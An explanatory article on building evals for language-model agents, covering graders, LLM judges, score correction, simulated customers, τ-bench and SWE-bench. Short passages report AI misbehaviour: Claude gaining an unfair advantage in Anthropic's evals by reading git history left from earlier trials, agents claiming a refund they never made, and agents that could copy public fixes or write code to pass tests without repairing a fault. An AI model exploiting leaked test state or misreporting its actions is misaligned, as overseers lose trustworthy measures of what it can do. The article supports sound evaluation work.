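# Evals for language-model systems: single tests, test suites, and the comparison with test-driven development

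## What is an eval?

An eval (short for "evaluation") is a repeatable test of a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which takes in text and writes text in reply. Someone gives the system a fixed input and scores the result by a rule written in advance. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the term similarly, as an input to an AI followed by "grading logic" applied to its output. Companies that train models use evals to compare models, while companies that build products on them use evals to check whether the product works and whether a recent change broke anything.

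### One eval, step by step

Suppose an online shop has a support agent on its website. An agent here is a language model with tools, so it can act as well as write. This one can look up, cancel and refund orders. To check whether it deals properly with damaged goods, the shop's staff write a single test case, which practitioners call a *task*.

| Part of the task | What the staff write down |
|---|---|
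| Customer's message | "The kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked. Please refund it to my card." |
| Starting database (the shop's records) | Order 4471: kettle £38, lamp £24, paid by card, arrived 2 March, no refunds |
| Date of the test | 5 March |
| Shop's policy | Refund the price of any damaged item that a customer reports within 30 days |
| Criterion of success | The records end with exactly one new refund, of £38, for the kettle, to the customer's card, and no other change |

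One attempt at the task is called a *trial*, and it involves two pieces of software. The *eval harness* runs the test. It sets up the records, sends the customer's message, and saves the results. The *agent harness*, or scaffold, is the software around the model that turns it into an agent. A language model on its own only produces text. To use the refund tool, it writes a request in an agreed format, and the agent harness carries out the request and returns the result. The live shop needs the agent harness but not the eval harness.

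In an example trial, the eval harness loads a fresh copy of the test records and delivers the message. The model outputs a tool call to look up order 4471, and the agent harness returns the two items with their prices. The model then outputs a call to refund £38 for the kettle, and the agent harness enters the refund in the records. Finally, the model writes to the customer, "I've refunded £38 to your card." The *transcript* is the full record of every message, tool call and tool result. The *outcome* is the state of the shop's records at the end.

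The *grader* then compares the final records with the criterion and returns "pass" or "fail". Here the grader is a few lines of code, but it can also be a person or another language model. The eval harness stores the verdict with the transcript, along with the version of the agent that was tested. The verdict covers the model and the agent harness together. If the model requested the right refund but faulty software dropped the request, the trial still fails because the customer didn't get the refund.

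### Why the grader looks at the records

The grader in this example ignores the agent's closing message because a language model can write "I've refunded £38" without having called the refund tool, or after the tool returned an error. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with an announcement that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that searched the reply for the word "refunded" would pass an agent that had refunded nothing, or one that had refunded the lamp by mistake.

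Product teams arrived at the same check. *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024) describes tests for Lucy, an assistant for estate agents that can add people to a customer database. Each test prompts Lucy to create a contact and then to find it. If the database doesn't return exactly one result, either creating or finding the contact went wrong.

What the agent tells the customer can also matter, and then it needs its own check. The closest published test set to the shop example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a shared set with an invented shop of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items from the same order. The shop's policy allows only the return or the exchange, so she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to be told both amounts. The agent passes if the bottle's return is the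 only change to the database at the end and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the two scores are multiplied, so failing either check fails the trial.

Passing an eval shows only that the system met the eval's criterion, so even these two checks let some bad behaviour through. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could issue the return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which their policy requires, and still pass.

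### The simpler case: questions put to a bare model

Many evals involve no tools or records. *Building evals* (Albert, 2024) gives a small example that asks a model how many legs an animal has. Each of its three questions has a "golden answer" fixed beforehand: 2 for a human, 0 for a snake, and 5 for a fox that lost a leg, magically grew it back and gained an extra one. The model must reply with only a number, the grader checks for an exact match, and the score is the percentage of matches. In the demonstration, the model answered all three correctly.

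Here the reply is the whole result, so the grader only has to check the text. With a refund, the model's report can differ from what actually happened. In another of Albert's examples, someone asks the model to email Jane about meeting at 9am. The bare model should decline because it can't send email. If the same model is inside a product with an email tool, it should send the email, so checking the reply is no longer enough and the grader must look for a sent message.

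### What "small" and "repeatable" require

A small eval covers one situation. Husain recommends dividing a product into features and each feature into scenarios. Lucy's property search had three scenarios, in which a request matches one listing, several, or none. For the shop, the cracked kettle is one task and a request to cancel an order that has already left the warehouse is another. Narrow tasks help because a failure gives some hint of where to look, which evaluation data does not always provide. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 19 people who build products on language models, describes practitioners who had collected evaluation data but could not tell whether the prompt (the written instructions to the model), the document search or the model itself was at fault.

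"Repeatable" means that someone else could run the same test next month under the same conditions. This requires a fixed input, a clean start and a written criterion, each of which is easier to get wrong than it sounds. Results may still vary because a model can handle the same request differently each time, so teams often run several trials of a task.

The fixed input includes details that are easy to overlook, such as the date. If the kettle test used the real date, the 30-day limit would run out in April, and an agent that correctly refused the refund would start to fail. In *τ-bench*, a second language model plays the customer, so the customer's exact words vary. The fixed part is a hidden instruction about who the customer is and what they want. Yao and colleagues ran trials and rewrote these instructions until each allowed only one correct end state. If an instruction left out the preferred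 payment method, for instance, the money could go to a different place in each trial.

A clean start means that nothing carries over from one trial to the next. If the eval harness failed to reset the shop's records, the second trial would begin with the kettle's refund already in place, and a grader that only checked whether a refund existed would pass an agent that did nothing. Real cases can be less obvious. Anthropic found that in some of its internal evals, Claude had gained an unfair advantage by looking through the saved history of changes from earlier trials.

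The criterion should be clear enough that two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict, as Anthropic recommends. Suppose the shop had also charged £4 for delivery, and one member of staff would refund it but another would not. Until the policy settles the matter, a "fail" may mean only that whoever wrote the task disagrees with everyone else. The agent must also be able to find out everything the grader will check. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found cases where the task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the grader looked for it in one particular place.

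An eval takes much more work than the usual alternative, which is to type in a few requests, read the replies and form an opinion. Practitioners call this a "vibe check", and it is a reasonable thing to do. Anthropic acknowledges that teams get surprisingly far at first with manual testing and intuition. Van der Maden and colleagues go further and argue that such interpretive practices are a necessary adaptation to systems whose output varies so much, and that they need to be supported more than replaced. Reading replies is also how a team discovers faults that no one thought to test for.

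Judging an agent by eye is not a reliable way to compare versions. Someone who tries five requests in March and five different ones in April, in a different mood, cannot tell whether the agent got better. Husain saw this problem with the assistant Lucy. Fixing one fault caused others, and the team had little beyond vibe checks to show how well Lucy did across its tasks. A stored task gives every later version of the agent the same cracked-kettle request under the same conditions.

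### Benchmarks and product evals

People use the word "eval" to mean either a *benchmark* or a *product eval*. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks used to compare different models or systems, usually with a published ranking. A product eval tests one application with its own prompts, tools and code. The kettle task is a product eval, while the legs quiz could be expanded into a benchmark. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) makes the same distinction between "frontier evals" of general models and "contextual evals" of a particular product or workflow, and van der Maden and colleagues call the two model-level and product-level evaluation.

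A high benchmark score is weak evidence of how well the shop's agent will work, mainly because the benchmark doesn't include the shop's refund policy or tools. A fault in either can make the agent fail, even if its model tops every ranking. This is true even of *τ-bench*, which closely resembles the example. In its invented shop, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. If a real shop accepts a second return, its agent should too, but an agent would score higher on *τ-bench* by refusing it.

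Rankings can also change with the subject matter. *CoEval* (2026), which presents a tool for building custom evals, ranks the same six models in four domains, including code explanation and mathematical word problems. Three different models came first in the four domains, and one model ranged from first place to fifth. The model that led the pooled ranking was best in only one domain, so a buyer who relied on that ranking would have picked the wrong model for the other three. The average agreement between domains, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.19, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This means that if one model beat another in one domain, it also did so in a second domain about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The exact figure deserves little weight, because six models are few, some of the changes in rank may be chance, and the finding supports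 the case for the paper's own tool.

Benchmarks are still useful to the shop. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in research, industry and policy who had used benchmarks or decided against them. It found that a low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score did not guarantee deployment, and product teams often built internal tests to decide. The shop could do the same, using public scores to draw up a shortlist of models and its own tasks to choose among them.

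### Where the word and the tools come from

Shared test sets are much older than language models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces many of the principles to Bill Highleyman's 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters. Highleyman posted the data to other researchers. The practice took hold in the 1980s, when, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted a "Common Task Framework" for speech recognition and machine translation. DARPA's speech programme led to TIMIT, one of the first widely used benchmarks. Benchmarks of this period had one part for training a system and another for testing it. Researchers had long split data this way, but *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) identifies a whole field's reuse of the same split data to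 rank competing methods as the novelty that transformed machine learning.

In March 2023 OpenAI released its testing software, OpenAI Evals, as open source alongside the model GPT-4. The company used it to find shortcomings and catch regressions in its models, and suggested that customers use it to track how their own products performed as models changed. The payments company Stripe was already using it to test a documentation tool. In his essay a year later, Husain advised product teams to build tests specific to their own problem and not to rely on generic ones.

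Several open tools now serve as eval harnesses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, from May 2024, builds an eval from a dataset, "solvers" that produce the answers and "scorers" that grade them. Anthropic lists others, including Harbor, which runs agents in isolated environments, and Langfuse and Phoenix, which also record what a live system does. OpenAI planned to close its hosted Evals platform, which is separate from its 2023 software, on 30 November 2026, according to its guide. It has published instructions for moving to Promptfoo, an open-source tool. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was acquiring the tool's maker, which has promised to maintain the open-source version and keep supporting other companies' models.

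The vocabulary of evals has not settled. When the programmer Simon Willison released a small eval tool called smevals in July 2026, he wrote that working out the terms had taken more time than any other part of the project. In smevals, an "eval" is a collection of tasks, which Anthropic calls a suite, and a "run" is roughly what Anthropic calls a trial.

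## How does a grader decide whether an answer passes?

The grader for the kettle task checks the shop's records, but those records don't show everything that matters. An agent can refund the right amount and still leave the customer confused, or turn a customer away by quoting a policy that doesn't exist. Teams therefore use a mix of code, language models and people as graders. In an example from Anthropic, code checks that a refund agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund within a limit, marked the ticket as resolved and finished within ten turns. A language model then reads the transcript and decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up.

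### Code

The simplest code grader checks for an exact match. In Albert's legs quiz, it is a single line of Python that passes "2" and fails "two". A grader this strict can reject correct answers. One benchmark's grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…".

A looser grader searches the reply for a pattern. The shop could require "£38" to appear somewhere in the agent's message, which would allow any wording around the figure. But the pattern would also match "I'm unable to refund the £38", and it would miss "38 pounds".

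Other code graders test what the agent produced and ignore the wording. For an agent that writes software, that means running the software. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from bug reports on popular Python projects, a solution passes only if the tests that failed before now pass and the other tests still pass. In the shop example, the equivalent is the check on the shop's records.

Code is fast, cheap to run and returns the same result every time, so both Anthropic and Albert recommend it wherever the criterion allows. But it checks only what someone thought to specify. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) measured how well a very crude check works, using 2,160 trials of airline and shop agents on τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*. Two people labelled 120 of the trials. The crude check tested only whether the task required a change to the database and whether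 the agent made one. It would pass the shop's agent even if the agent refunded the lamp instead of the kettle. Im's estimates imply that this check passed about half of the trials that people would have failed, while the benchmark's own grader, which compares the whole final database with the correct one, passed about a sixth of them.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model whose prompt contains the answer and instructions for grading it. Albert gives the judge a *rubric*, a written account of what a correct answer must include, and tells it to reason first and then write "correct" or "incorrect" between two tags. A few lines of code extract that word and count it. This step can fail if the judge doesn't follow the format. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tried 37 models as judges and dropped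 seven at the outset because they failed to produce the requested format in at least 90 per cent of replies.

One rubric item for the shop might be whether the agent told the customer how much it had refunded and where the money would go. The prompt can also include a reference answer, which helps when the judge model lacks the facts. Albert asked a model who won the 2024 Super Bowl, and it replied that the game hadn't taken place yet, because its training data ended earlier. The same model could still grade that reply because the grading prompt included the winner.

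In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two replies and picks the better one. This suits a team choosing between two versions of an agent when neither reply is plainly wrong, but the judge's choice can depend on which reply comes first. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested thirteen models as judges on 650 questions with six answers each, and asked about every pair in both orders. The best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where all six answers came from a single model, as the shop's two versions might. Having the judge write its own rubric before comparing reduced the contradictions between the two orders by 16 per cent.

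A more serious error for the shop is that a judge may pass a pleasant conversation in which the agent did something forbidden. Suppose the kettle arrived six weeks ago. The 30-day limit has run out, but the agent refunds it anyway and the customer leaves happy. Im found 11 such trials among the 120 labelled ones, including one in which an airline agent cancelled a booking when the policy required it to refuse. The judge passed all 11, even with the policy document in its prompt. It gave the same verdict twice on 98.2 per cent of all trials but agreed with the benchmark's database check on only 56.2 per cent, so getting the same verdict again is poor evidence that the verdict is right.

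That judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. The strongest judge Im tried passed 6 of the 11. With the policy in its prompt, it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the trials that people had considered correct.

*SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A judge built on GPT-5.5 matched human verdicts on 96 per cent of 941 decisions, about as often as two runs of the judge matched each other. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) falls in between, with judges misclassifying 9 to 24 per cent of attempts by agents that operate phones. These studies used different judges and different questions, so the shop can't tell from their figures how well its own judge will do.

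### People

People can grade almost anything, and teams use their verdicts to check the other graders, but people are slow. Feng and colleagues' human graders, all graduate-level researchers, took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare two answers of similar quality. At that rate, a hundred comparisons take more than 17 hours.

Human graders miss things too. Someone on the shop's staff might read "I've refunded £38" and pass the trial without noticing that the tool call sent the money to store credit instead of the card. A poor interface makes this more likely. In *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) describes a tool that asked him to skim long conversations in a text file and report any wrong labels in a separate chat. In an FAQ, he and Shreya Shankar recommend showing the resulting database record beside the conversation and asking the reviewer a question about the result, such as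 whether the customer has an appointment.

Careful reviewers can still disagree. Im and a second annotator read the same policy but agreed in only 65 per cent of trials on whether the agent had followed it. After they met to settle the criterion and graded again, agreement rose to 74 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still only 0.31, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. None of the automatic graders matched the final labels on this question better than a rule that called every trial compliant.

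Husain and Shankar advise most companies to let one expert in the field decide whether an answer passes. That gives the judge a consistent standard to match, though the expert can still be wrong about what the policy means or what customers need. The expert's standard may also shift during grading.

### Grading the outcome or the path

To reduce their disagreement, Im's annotators decided to judge the final state and ignore missteps that the agent had corrected. Anthropic also generally prefers to grade the result, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer didn't expect. In the kettle test, a grader that required looking up order 4471 by number would fail an agent that found the order in the customer's account.

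Sometimes, though, the grader also needs to check the steps the system took. A refund requested by an impostor can leave the same record as one requested by the customer, so Anthropic's example has good reason to require an identity check. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues of the same airline tasks, in which 8 to 17 per cent of the calls that changed the database broke the policy even when the final database was correct. A sensible compromise is for the shop's grader to require a particular step only where the shop's policy requires it.

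### Pass or fail, a scale, or partial credit

A grader can also return a number, such as a rating from 1 to 5 for how clearly the agent explained the refund. Husain and Shankar argue against this in *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025). They say the difference between a 3 and a 4 is subjective, and graders who are unsure often settle on the middle of the scale. Pass or fail forces them to decide what is good enough. They also say a scale needs more examples to show a difference between versions. That is plausible when the ratings are erratic, but when graders use the scale consistently, a pass/fail score needs more examples because it discards information. Husain and Shankar present their advice as opinion from experience and offer no experiment to support it.

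Anthropic argues for partial credit. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and should score higher. If every unfinished refund scores zero, a team can't see when its agent is getting closer to completing one.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because Husain and Shankar replace a scale with separate yes-or-no checks, which also record partial progress. The positions differ on whether to add the checks up, since an average can rise while the agent gets worse at what customers came for. Suppose the old version verifies the customer in 80 of 100 trials, identifies the problem in 80 and makes the refund in 90. The new version manages 90, 90 and 80. The average rises from 83 to 87, but the agent makes ten fewer refunds.

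Husain and Shankar prefer a "pass all" rate, the share of trials that pass every check, with the rate for each check listed underneath. They also suggest counting faults that should block a release separately from those the team can tolerate. For the shop, the "pass all" rate is the safer basis for deciding whether to release a version, while the rates for individual checks show the partial progress that Anthropic wants to see.

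### One question at a time

Graders work best when each one checks a single rule. The tool that Husain tried built one grader for an apartment-leasing assistant that transfers callers to a person. A transfer passed only if the assistant asked for confirmation exactly once, said nothing between the caller's consent and the transfer, stayed silent afterwards and never described its tools aloud. A "fail" from this grader doesn't show which rule the assistant broke. Husain thought that only the confirmation rule needed a language model and that code could have checked the rest.

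*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) had a judge grade each subgoal of a task separately and took the majority verdict over several runs. Agreement with a human grader was high, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. This shows that narrow questions can work well, but not how much better they work than a single broad question.

Dividing the work also makes it easier to notice a missing question. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a live agent that takes food and drink orders. Its judge scored conversations on intent, brand voice and personalisation, but had no category for mistakes in the customer's basket or in confirming an order. The judge often described these mistakes in its notes, but in 113 of 114 such cases it filed them under "brand voice", so a team looking only at the scores would have concluded that the agent needed a better tone.

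A judge also needs an option for cases it can't decide. If the shop's judge sees only the messages, it can't determine whether the £38 reached the card, and a prompt that allows only "pass" or "fail" encourages a guess. Anthropic recommends also allowing "Unknown". The shop can then send trials marked "Unknown" to a person or a database check. It should report how many there were, because dropping them without saying so could remove the hardest cases from the score.

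### Checking a judge against human labels

Husain and Shankar recommend testing a judge before trusting it. An expert labels 100 to 200 transcripts as pass or fail for one specific fault, such as quoting a policy that doesn't exist. The team can put 10 to 20 per cent of the transcripts in the judge's prompt as examples. It runs the judge on another 40 to 45 per cent, reads the cases where judge and expert disagree, and revises the prompt. The team saves the rest to test the final prompt, because a prompt repeatedly adjusted to fit the same transcripts may do worse on new ones.

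Overall agreement is a misleading measure. If 90 of 100 answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 90 per cent of the time but catches none of the bad ones. The team should instead measure two rates: the share of good answers that the judge passes and the share of bad answers that it fails. Husain and Shankar suggest 30 to 50 examples of each kind in both the second and third sets, so the team may have to search for failures deliberately.

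Improving one rate often worsens the other, and which matters more depends on the use. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) chose a strict judge. Of the 56 attempts that at least two of its three human graders failed, the judge passed only 2. Most of its mistakes were failing attempts that the human graders had passed, so the reported scores understate how well the agents did. The shop might want a similarly strict judge for forbidden refunds, but a strict judge of tone could waste a lot of staff time on false alarms.

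### Correcting the score

Once a team knows the two rates, it can estimate the true pass rate from the reported one. Suppose a judge passes 90 per cent of good answers and fails 80 per cent of bad ones, and that it passes 740 of the agent's 1,000 answers. The numbers behind that score would be roughly these:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 694 | 77 | 771 |
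| Bad answers | 46 | 183 | 229 |
| All answers | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

The team sees only the bottom row. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recover the rest with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

true pass rate = (reported pass rate + share of bad answers failed − 1) ÷ (share of good answers passed + share of bad answers failed − 1)

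Here that gives (0.74 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), or 0.54 ÷ 0.70, which is about 77 per cent.

If the true pass rate is *t*, a judge that passes 90 per cent of good answers and, by mistake, 20 per cent of bad ones will report a rate of 0.90*t* + 0.20(1 − *t*), which simplifies to 0.20 + 0.70*t*. An agent with no good answers would therefore score 20 per cent. This judge overstates the true rate when it is below two-thirds and understates it when it is above. It also understates improvements, so a real gain of 5 points raises the score by only 3.5.

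A poor judge makes a real gain look much smaller. Im's estimates imply that the GPT-4.1 mini judge passed about 97 per cent of good trials and about 92 per cent of bad ones, so a real gain of 5 points would raise the reported score by only about 0.2 points. If a grader passes everything, the formula's denominator is zero and no correction is possible. Zhang and colleagues met this problem with the ordering agent. The automatic check that determined whether a version could be released ignored the judge's scores and reported no failures in 220 conversations.

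The corrected figure is uncertain because the two rates come from a limited number of labels. If the shop had measured them on 50 good and 50 bad answers, Lee and colleagues' method would give a margin of about 11 points on either side of the 77 per cent. Running more trials would barely narrow that margin, since most of it comes from the small set of labels.

A judge's error rates can also differ between the versions it compares. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one set of rates fits every model. Suppose the new version of the shop's agent is no better than the old one but sounds more confident, so the judge fails only 70 per cent of its bad answers instead of 80. The reported score rises from 74 to about 76 per cent. If the team corrects it with the old rates, they get 80 per cent, a false gain of 3 points. To avoid this, the shop needs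 labels for answers from both versions.

### How much the choice of judge matters

Teams that report a margin of error with their scores usually calculate it from how much the results vary between answers, so the margin shrinks as they add answers. But a different judge might have been stricter on all of them, and adding answers doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured this neglected uncertainty. One experiment used 141 answers that four models had given to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges graded the answers using five wordings of the grading prompt, with eight repeats. Messing then estimated how much each part of the set-up contributed to the variance of the average score, a measure of its uncertainty:

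| Source of variation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Which judge graded the answers | 43.8% |
| Differences between answers in the same category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular answers | 16.7% |
| A prompt wording affecting judges differently | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording on its own | under 0.5% |

Wording had almost no effect on average across the judges, but it did affect individual judges. Biskupski and Kleber also found that the most effective judge prompt depended heavily on the model, although they used older models and labels from a single person. A prompt that worked well for another team's judge therefore still needs to be tested on the judge that will use it.

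In the safety experiment and another on political ideology, the ordinary standard errors (the usual measure of chance error in an average) were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than Messing's corrected ones. The real uncertainty was roughly two to three times as large as a conventional report would have shown. The exact shares may be quite different for a shop, because 94 per cent of the safety answers were judged safe and most of the disagreement was over the few borderline ones.

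Collecting more data can make the false confidence worse. Messing also used judges to score answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' replies. A 95 per cent confidence interval should contain the target value, here the average over all the judges and prompt wordings, 95 per cent of the time. With one judge and one prompt, the interval from 2,000 comparisons contained it only 78 per cent of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around that judge's scores.

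The remedy is to use several judges and several wordings. In the safety experiment, Messing projected that using three of each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost of a single judge and wording. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the cost. However, averaging does not remove a mistake that all the judges share. If all three pass refunds that the policy forbids, the shop will get a precise but wrong estimate of the pass rate, and only a comparison with human labels or the shop's records will reveal the mistake.

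## How do you test a system that uses tools and takes many steps?

The kettle task was unusually simple because the customer gave the order number, the item and the payment method in one message. Many customers would write only that something arrived broken. The agent would then have to ask questions, look things up and act on what it found, and each step would affect the next.

### What changes when the system acts

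An early mistake can spoil later steps that the agent otherwise does correctly. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in real business software. One task required an account for a company called Arcturus Digital, with invoices and a payment recorded against it. Claude Opus 4.6 filled in the form incorrectly, creating an account for the company's contact, Elena Vasquez, and then attached the invoices and payment to her account. A balance report showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000, and the agent took this as confirmation.

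The grader searched for the company's account and didn't find it, so the agent lost 1 point out of 33. The agent lost another 9 points because four later checks failed for the same reason. Partial credit should show how far an agent got, but this scoring penalized one mistake five times.

Long tasks are hard to finish even without such knock-on effects. An agent that gets each of 12 independent steps right 95 per cent of the time will complete all 12 only 54 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues tested 14 models, all from May 2026 or earlier. The best partial score was 43.9 per cent, but no model completed more than 3.8 per cent of the tasks.

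The environment also changes as the agent works. Yao and colleagues describe a customer in *τ-bench*'s invented shop, which allows only one exchange per delivered order. The customer wanted to exchange two items, but the agent exchanged the first immediately, which made it impossible to exchange the second. A fixed script of customer messages would work badly here, because the customer's next message should depend on what the agent has done.

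Finally, more than one sequence of steps can be correct, as with the different ways of finding order 4471. Tests of agents therefore usually specify the starting point and the required result, and let the agent choose the steps in between.

### One trial from reset to final check

Suppose the shop rewrites the kettle task so that the customer begins with "My kettle arrived broken. Can I have my money back?" The eval harness first deletes anything left over from the previous trial, loads the test records and sets the date to 5 March. It starts the agent with its tools and the shop's policy. It also starts a second language model to play the customer, with a hidden instruction:

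> You are Dana Reid. Your new kettle arrived cracked. You want the money back on your card and will refuse store credit. You don't know the order number, but you will give your email address if asked. You are in a hurry.

The agent can't read this instruction, and the simulated customer can't see the agent's tool calls or the shop's records. They share only the messages they write to each other, as in a real conversation.

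After the opening message, the agent asks for an email address, uses it to find order 4471, and asks whether to refund £38 to the card. When the simulated customer agrees, the agent calls the refund tool and confirms the refund. The customer model has no further requests, so it outputs a marker that ends the conversation. If the marker never appears, the harness stops the trial after a set number of steps. The grader then checks the final records against the same criterion as before.

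### How τ-bench compares databases

*τ-bench* follows this procedure. In its shop, the agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database, and it may take at most 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls. Each of the 115 tasks comes with a list of the changes a correct agent would make. The grader compares the agent's final database with the one those changes produce. Looking up extra orders doesn't affect the comparison, but one missing or extra change fails the trial.

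Grading the outcome can fail a good result that the task's writer didn't anticipate. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the expected one.

Yao and colleagues also removed the policy from the agent's prompt to test how much the tasks depended on it. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 33.2 to 10.8 per cent on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2 to 56.8 per cent on the shop tasks. The model had evidently passed most of the shop tasks through common sense. A shop could run the same experiment on its own agent. If the pass rate barely falls, the tasks are a poor test of whether the agent follows the policy.

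τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers can also use tools. For example, the agent might ask the simulated customer to turn off airplane mode, and the customer then calls a tool that changes the settings of a simulated phone. At the end, the test checks whether the phone has a working connection. The pass rates of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both 2025 models, were roughly 20 percentage points lower when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled the phone themselves.

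### How realistic is a simulated customer?

A simulated customer can make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people review conversations from τ²-bench and found customer errors in 40 per cent of the shop conversations. In 12 per cent of the shop conversations, the error made the task impossible to complete. In the telephone company conversations, the figures were lower, at 16 and 6 per cent, which they attribute to the customer's tools limiting what it could do. Anyone reading a failed transcript should therefore check the customer's messages as well as the agent's.

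Even a simulator that follows its instructions may be easier for an agent to deal with than a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in 165 *τ-bench* tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 per cent of trials with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Simulated customers tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers at once, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. Simulated customers also complained less. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's, and 1 per cent were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. The people were role-playing, so customers with their own money at stake may be harder still to deal with.

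The people playing customers also often disagreed with the database check, and considered 70.6 per cent of the trials that failed it successful. Some of them may have been wrong, because they couldn't see the database and might not have noticed a refund sent to the wrong place. But they also rated a third of the passed trials as unsuccessful or only partly successful, which suggests that the final records don't capture everything customers care about.

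Telling the simulator to behave more like a person may not help. In a small experiment on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt based on their findings. It made some of the simulator's habits more human but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulators made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, so a team can't correct its score by subtracting a fixed amount. Changing the model that played the customer moved the success rate by up to 9 points.

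The shop should therefore use the same simulator when it compares the two versions of its agent. To find out how the agent handles real customers, the shop can have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, as Zhou and colleagues advise.

### How SWE-bench uses hidden tests

SWE-bench tests agents that repair software, using tasks drawn from repairs that programmers have already made. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, an *issue* reports a bug or requests a feature, and a *pull request* proposes a change to the code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests.

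They then separated each pull request into the repair and the tests, and ran the tests with and without the repair. They kept a task only if at least one test failed without the repair and passed with it, which left 2,294 tasks.

The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the repair, but not the tests. One example in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) comes from SymPy, a mathematics library, where a function called kernS crashed when given the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The agent must find the cause and edit the code. The eval harness then runs two groups of hidden tests:

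| Group | Before the repair | After the agent's edit | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass | Fail | Must pass | The edit resolves the issue |
| Pass-to-pass | Pass | Must still pass | The edit hasn't broken anything else |

In the SymPy task, the fail-to-pass test gives kernS the same expression and checks the result. The second group is usually much larger, with a median of 51 tests per task. Every test in both groups must pass, so an agent gets no credit for fixing the crash if it breaks another function. Hiding the tests matters because an agent that could read them might write code that passes them without fixing the underlying fault.

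SWE-bench accepts any code that passes its tests, so a task can have many acceptable end results, whereas a *τ-bench* task has only one. But a hidden SWE-bench test may check for something that isn't in the issue. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken in some way.

### Keeping trials apart

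Each trial needs its own clean environment, and restoring the visible files may not be enough. Programmers usually track their changes with git, a program that keeps earlier versions of the code. If an eval harness restores the files but leaves git's history in place, the next agent can look up what the previous one did. Claude gained an unfair advantage this way in some of Anthropic's internal evals.

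SWE-bench tasks have a second leak, because the real fix is public. An agent may find it in the project's later history or download it from GitHub. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes how it moved the original history to a hidden folder, gave the agent a new history with a single entry, and blocked access to GitHub. It restored the original history only for grading.

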